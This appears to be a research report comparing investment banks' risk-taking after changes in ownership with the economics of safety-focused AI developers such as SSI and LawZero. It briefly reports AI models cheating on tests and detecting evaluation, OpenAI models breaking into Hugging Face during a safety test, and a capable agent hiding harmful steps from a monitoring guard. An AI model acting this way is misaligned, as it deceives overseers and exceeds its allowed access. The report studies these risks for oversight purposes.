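The best direct evidence is recent and covers very few banks. Diao and colleagues looked for changes of legal form at 120 investment banks and found 16, but only six had enough data from before and after the change. For each bank, they compared the companies whose shares and bonds it sold in the four years before it limited its owners' liability with those in the four years after. They then subtracted the change at banks of similar standing that had kept their legal form.

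| Companies the banks served | Average | Change after liability was limited |
|---|---|---|
| New listings by companies under eight years old | 45.5% of listings | 13 points higher |
| New listings by technology companies | About 50% of listings | 11 points higher |
| Volatility of daily returns in the month after listing | 3.8% | 0.6–0.7 points higher |
| Underpricing of newly listed shares | 17.4% | 9.5 points higher |
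| Credit rating of bond issuers | – | About one notch lower |

These banks took on riskier clients, but Diao and colleagues found no sign that they checked clients less carefully. The time between announcing a share sale and completing it didn't get shorter, and clients were no more likely to perform badly afterwards. So the banks may have accepted more risk knowingly, and some young companies probably benefited. But existing clients' shares fell by an average of 0.4% when their bank announced the change. Smaller clients, and those that had sold shares through the bank, later cut their investment by 12–14%.

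The study doesn't prove that limited liability caused the change. The banks chose when to give up their old form, and a bank that expected to do riskier business might have limited its owners' liability before taking it on. Diao and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole change, because the banks mainly wanted capital for trading, not for selling companies' shares. Older research on commercial banks supports them. For example, Grossman, whom they cite, found that before the Great Depression, American banks took less risk in states where shareholders had to pay extra if the bank failed.

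Chen and colleagues studied client loyalty rather than risk. In a sample of 16,280 share and bond sales from 1960 to 1998, fewer than 40% of clients left their previous bank before 1973, compared with about half from 1985 onwards. Clients were more likely to leave banks that had more capital or partners, or had gone public. This fits the idea that clients trusted the larger banks less, though some may have left because it had become easier to shop around.

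The evidence on stock market listings is stronger because it covers many more banks. *The Stock Market and Bank Risk-Taking* (Falato and Scharfstein, 2025) compared commercial banks that went public with banks that filed to but withdrew. An earlier version also included private banks bought by listed companies, and covered nearly 1,300 banks that listed or were bought and 227 whose deals fell through. Government examiners rate banks from 1 (safest) to 5, and the ratings of banks that listed or were bought worsened by 0.22 points compared with the others, which is a large change for a single bank because most banks' ratings vary little over time.

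The two groups might have differed in other ways, so Falato and Scharfstein also used the fact that deals often collapse when bank shares fall soon after the announcement. Such a fall has little to do with how much risk a particular bank wants to take in later years, and they found the same result. Risk did not rise when one private bank bought another. Six quarters after the deal, the banks' quarterly return on equity was 0.9 percentage points higher than before, relative to the comparison group, but after four years it was 1.1 points lower, as one would expect if they had been gambling. *Bank Risk-Taking and the Real Economy* (Falato, Favara and Scharfstein, 2026), a related study, found that listed banks also relaxed their mortgage standards much more than private ones during the American housing boom.

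Diao and colleagues found no similar shift to riskier clients among investment banks that went public without changing their owners' liability. The two findings can both be right, because selling other companies' shares is a different business from lending, and the study might have missed a moderate effect because it covered only a small group of investment banks.

OpenAI gave up its original legal form for a similar reason, but it did so in less than four years, while Goldman Sachs stayed private for 29 years after the exchange changed its rules. However, OpenAI's directors had a duty to the public and no fortune at stake, whereas the bank's partners were protecting themselves. Some of the extra risk that banks took after going public may have come from removing the partners' personal liability, which OpenAI's leaders never had.

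Anthropic's owners also had limited liability before its listing, so Falato and Scharfstein's results are more relevant to it. They found that risk rose more at banks where shareholders had stronger rights and where investors traded their shares more often. The founders' voting control at Anthropic should weaken shareholders' pressure to take risks. But risk also rose more at banks whose chief executives actively traded the bank's shares, so how much stock Anthropic's leaders sell, and when, is worth watching.

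Some bankers kept working in small firms by specializing in advice, which needs much less capital than trading. In 1988 Bruce Wasserstein and Joseph Perella left First Boston, a large investment bank, to start a firm that concentrated on advising companies about mergers. A small firm of this kind could still compete for the most important deals. AI developers have no similar way to train a frontier model without a lot of capital.

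## Whether a safety-focused newcomer can still reach the frontier

A new developer that puts safety first would need far more money than Anthropic did when it started. Anthropic raised about $700 million in its first two large funding rounds, in 2021 and 2022. To match the leading models, a newcomer would probably have to spend more than $20 billion in 2027 alone, unless it found a much cheaper way to train them. The best-funded safety-focused newcomer, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has raised about $8 billion in total. Others rely on donations and public money, or do safety work that doesn't require a frontier model.

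### What a newcomer would need in 2027

OpenAI's final training runs would cost roughly $2.5 billion in 2026, if its computing is divided as in recent years. Epoch AI puts the company's total computing bill for the year at about $50 billion. The estimate assumes that half of this, $25 billion, goes to research and training, as in 2025, and that final training runs take about a tenth of that half, as in 2024.

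A newcomer would have to match those runs and pay for the experiments that precede them. MiniMax, which could learn from what the leaders had already tried, spent 23% of its research computing on final runs. A newcomer with the same share would need about $11 billion at this year's costs. The table also shows the amount needed if costs double in 2027 or rise 3.5-fold, the recent rate for frontier training.

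| What the newcomer pays for | 2026 costs | Costs double | Costs rise 3.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs only | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | $9 billion |
| Final runs, plus experiments on MiniMax's pattern | $11 billion | $22 billion | $38 billion |
| All the research computing OpenAI uses | $25 billion | $50 billion | $88 billion |

The middle figure of $22 billion seems a reasonable guess. It could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because the shares come from different companies and years, and it leaves out salaries.

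For comparison, Thinking Machines, a start-up with no special focus on safety, plans to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems, starting in early 2027. An owner who spread the cost of a gigawatt data centre over five years would need about $8.5 billion a year before interest and profit, which is well under half of $22 billion. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* reports that the company's first model ranked thirteenth of roughly 100 on one index when it came out, and forecasts that the company will reach the top five in about 2032.

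### Private money without a product

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. He promised that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, and that it would do nothing else until then. He told Bloomberg that this would leave the company "fully insulated from the outside pressures" of selling a complicated product, according to GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?*. Investors were therefore buying shares in a company that didn't intend to earn anything for years, and were paying mostly for Sutskever's record and ideas.

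FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) counts three rounds of investment in Safe Superintelligence (SSI): $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, and $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026. Neither SSI nor Nvidia disclosed the last figure, which Deepa Seetharaman of Reuters got from a person briefed on the deal. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites PitchBook's total of more than $7 billion. That total probably includes some of Nvidia's money, because Sutskever said in November 2025 that SSI had raised $3 billion.

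SSI expects the deal to give it ten times as much computing within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). $5 billion would rent the equivalent of about 285,000 H100 chips for a year at $2 an hour each. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading American developers, had more than twice that at the end of 2025.

Nvidia gets a stake in return, which would be about 14% if the valuation before the deal was still $32 billion. Nvidia (2026) also mentions the "rare access" it had to SSI's secret research before investing, and SSI's help in developing future computing platforms. The deal also takes business from Google, since SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Globes expects the money to return to Nvidia when SSI buys its processors (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language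 model*, 2026).

This is a small bet for Nvidia, about 0.1% of its market value. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) reports that on the day of the announcement, Nvidia was also considering a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI data centre and a separate deal to finance $350 billion of chips for OpenAI. A chipmaker can easily afford to back a careful newcomer, but it has reason to offer far more to whoever will buy the most chips.

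### The bet on a cheaper method

SSI is trying to get around the cost problem by finding a better method. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that today's approach will "go some distance and then peter out". People learn new skills from far fewer examples than AI models need, and he thinks a principle that explains this would be worth more than extra chips. He pointed out that researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with at most 64 chips per experiment. He also argued that rivals' advantage is smaller than their budgets suggest, because much of the money goes to serving customers and building product features.

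Patel wasn't fully convinced and asked how SSI would know which of 50 promising ideas was the next transformer, given that the original became important only after researchers had tested it at larger and larger scales. He also cited estimates that OpenAI spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, which was more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that OpenAI spreads its computing over many projects. But he accepted that more computing helps a developer that wants to build the best system, especially when everyone uses similar methods.

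If SSI spent $4 billion on computing in 2027, half of everything it has raised, the estimate for that year implies that its method would have to be about 5.5 times as efficient as a typical newcomer's to reach the frontier. Better training methods have recently halved the cost of a given ability about every eight months, so SSI would have to be about 20 months ahead of the field. A small team with an original idea might manage that, but it would be much harder to do by improving on what everyone else is doing.

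Even then, SSI might not stay ahead for long. Sutskever expects that when one company produces something new, the others won't know how it works but will know it is possible and try to figure it out. A rival that succeeded could apply the same idea with several times as much computing.

FutureSearch expects SSI to reach the frontier in April 2031, though its range runs from November 2027 to July 2039. It expects SSI to have 0.29 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2028, less than a sixth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. In a separate forecast, FutureSearch gives early 2029 as the median date and mentions two further handicaps: SSI has to switch from Google's chips to Nvidia's, and it has no customers to learn from.

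### Two years of silence

SSI has kept its promise to release nothing early. By 14 November 2026 it had published no model, product, paper or demonstration, according to FutureSearch (2026). Gavin Baker, one of its investors, had said a model would come out in August, but none did. Globes reported around the same time that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. The report gives no source, but if it is right, SSI isn't completely insulated from commercial pressure. Sutskever did refuse when Meta offered to buy SSI in 2025, though Gross left for Meta.

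SSI has softened its promise to go straight to superintelligence. When Patel asked whether that was still the plan, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He said that it might take too long, and that he had come to see more value in letting people experience powerful AI before it becomes overwhelming, because even those who build it find it hard to imagine. He added that any release would be gradual. These are respectable safety reasons for changing the plan, but they are also convenient for SSI. The company may need $22 billion, and to raise that much at its last known valuation it would have to sell about 40% of itself. Revenue would make those shares easier to sell.

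Very little is public about how SSI practises safety. Its founding announcement promised very rapid progress on capabilities, with safety that "always remains ahead", as quoted in *Ex-OpenAI chief scientist Ilys Sutskever launches new AI startup*. In late 2025 the updates page on SSI's website had only notices about funding and leadership (SSI, 2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with published safety policies that year, and SSI wasn't one of them.

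Sutskever has said he wants to build an AI that cares about sentient life. He thinks this may be easier than building one that cares only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so such a system might not keep humans in control. Sutskever conceded that this might not be the best goal, and said it would help if somebody could cap the power of the strongest systems.

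US state laws may not require SSI to disclose more. California and New York require a published safety framework only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue. SSI has no revenue, so it would be exempt however much it spent on a frontier model. California would still require it to report serious incidents once it had trained a large enough model.

### LawZero and public money

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, started the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. It had 15 staff and $30 million from donors, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Hemmadi's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (2025) reports that a Gates Foundation grant helped bring the total to more than $35 million by August.

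Donors funded a research programme and got no share of future profits. LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own. It would estimate how likely a statement is to be true, using text that marks the context of each claim, such as whether it is only something somebody said. Bengio and his colleagues have argued formally that such a system could honestly predict an agent's actions and their consequences without becoming an agent itself. An organisation could then use it as a guard on another company's AI agent. Scientist AI would estimate the chance that an action proposed by the agent would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was above a set limit.

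Public money has made LawZero much bigger. In February 2026 the Canadian government signed a letter of intent to support it, and LawZero began raising money to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*). In September LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars, or roughly US$215 million. The funding will also bring a LawZero office to Berlin and a computing partnership to Canada (Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

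This is a large sum for safety research, but it would pay Anthropic's recent computing bill for only about two days. If LawZero spent all of it on renting chips, it could have about 12,000 H100s for a year, or 1% of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. The two governments would have to provide about 100 times as much to cover the $22 billion.

LawZero may not need to reach the frontier, because a guard doesn't have to write software or run a business. But it does have to understand what an agent's actions will lead to. If a much more capable agent could hide a harmful step in a plan that the guard couldn't follow, the guard would have to improve along with the agents, and LawZero would face the same rising costs as everyone else. Nobody yet knows how far behind the agents a guard can safely be. Running the guard also takes computing power, which whoever deploys the agent would have to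 pay for.

Other governments are supporting AI developers for different reasons. Britain's Sovereign AI fund has invested in Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion to build systems that learn from experience instead of human data. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that Switzerland is advancing a public project similar to the safety-first kind its researchers recommend, but gives no budget.

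Some researchers have proposed a shared international laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre that European countries fund together. If ten countries split a cost of $22 billion a year equally, each would pay $2.2 billion. A rich state could afford that, but every year it would be paying about ten times the amount Canada and Germany have jointly promised LawZero. The countries would also have to keep paying as the cost rose and agree on who could use the models.

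### Safety work below the frontier

Many safety researchers study models that anyone can download instead of trying to train a frontier model. These models trail the American frontier by about seven months on average. Renting 64 H100s for a year costs about $1.1 million, so a small nonprofit can run serious experiments on how models learn to deceive or how to detect deception. But researchers can't be sure their findings will hold for the next generation of models, and they can't study dangers that only the newest models pose.

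Rising costs affect the independent evaluators who test the newest models before release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers now had days instead of weeks to test a model. Many had to share one connection to a model with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits. Good tests also use more and more computing. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked for a harder test of hacking ability that used unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 of them would cost $1–2 million, not including the cost of running models on it.

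More money would solve only some of this. If a thorough evaluation needs 20,000 runs and the developer allows 1,000 a day, an evaluator with five days can finish only a quarter of it, whether its budget is $1 million or $10 million. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that the short deadlines, poor access and expensive tests all follow from developers' freedom to decide who sees their models. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill may also hesitate to publish bad news about that developer.

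A legal right of access would change that, but evaluators would then need the money to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to make developers submit models before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body. The centre couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so models would be released untested if the centre were understaffed. The institute suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

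Computing grants would cost little compared with a new frontier developer. If Anthropic gave evaluators computing worth 0.1% of its current computing bill, they would get about $40 million a year, more than LawZero's whole starting budget. Paying this into a common fund that someone else distributed would be better, so that evaluators weren't indebted to the company they were testing. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept evaluators inside their companies, who could avoid the usage limits and start testing during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, thinks testing has to start then, because a misaligned model could do harm before its release. OpenAI's models had just broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a safety test.

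The tests themselves are still unreliable, because models increasingly cheat on tests and detect when they are being tested. Extra computing may not help an evaluator work out how models behave when they do not detect a test.

### Whether another careful developer would help

Sutskever describes SSI as an attempt to be "a voice and a participant". A developer at the frontier can show that a safer design works, give customers and governments an alternative, and take part in any agreement to slow down. In the University of Chicago model, a firm or public project that credibly puts safety ahead of speed also encourages its rivals to slow down.

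The word "credibly" is a problem for SSI, because rivals can't copy practices they can't see or be reassured by a developer that might announce a superintelligence without warning. That possibility may even make them hurry. LawZero has more influence per dollar, since it publishes its arguments and wants other developers to use its guard. It also doesn't add a competitor to the race, as long as it doesn't sell a product that competes with those developers' agents.

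If a newcomer such as LawZero hires 200 people who would otherwise have made Anthropic's or OpenAI's models safer, much of the safety benefit of having the newcomer disappears. SSI has taken few senior people so far. It has only about 50 employees, and FutureSearch could publicly identify just two as former senior staff of the three biggest developers.

Timing matters more. FutureSearch argues that anyone who funds a newcomer is betting that AI won't soon automate AI research, because otherwise OpenAI or Anthropic will get there first. Sutskever guessed in 2025 that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. If he is right, SSI has time to make a difference. But if the leaders automate AI research in the next two or three years, a careful developer that reaches the frontier in 2031 will arrive after the most dangerous period has begun, and money spent on evaluators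 today would have done more good.

SSI's success could also create a danger. If SSI found a way to build a frontier model for a fifth of the usual cost, other developers who learned the method could do the same, including those that high costs now keep out. The secrecy that makes SSI so hard to check might then be the main thing delaying them.
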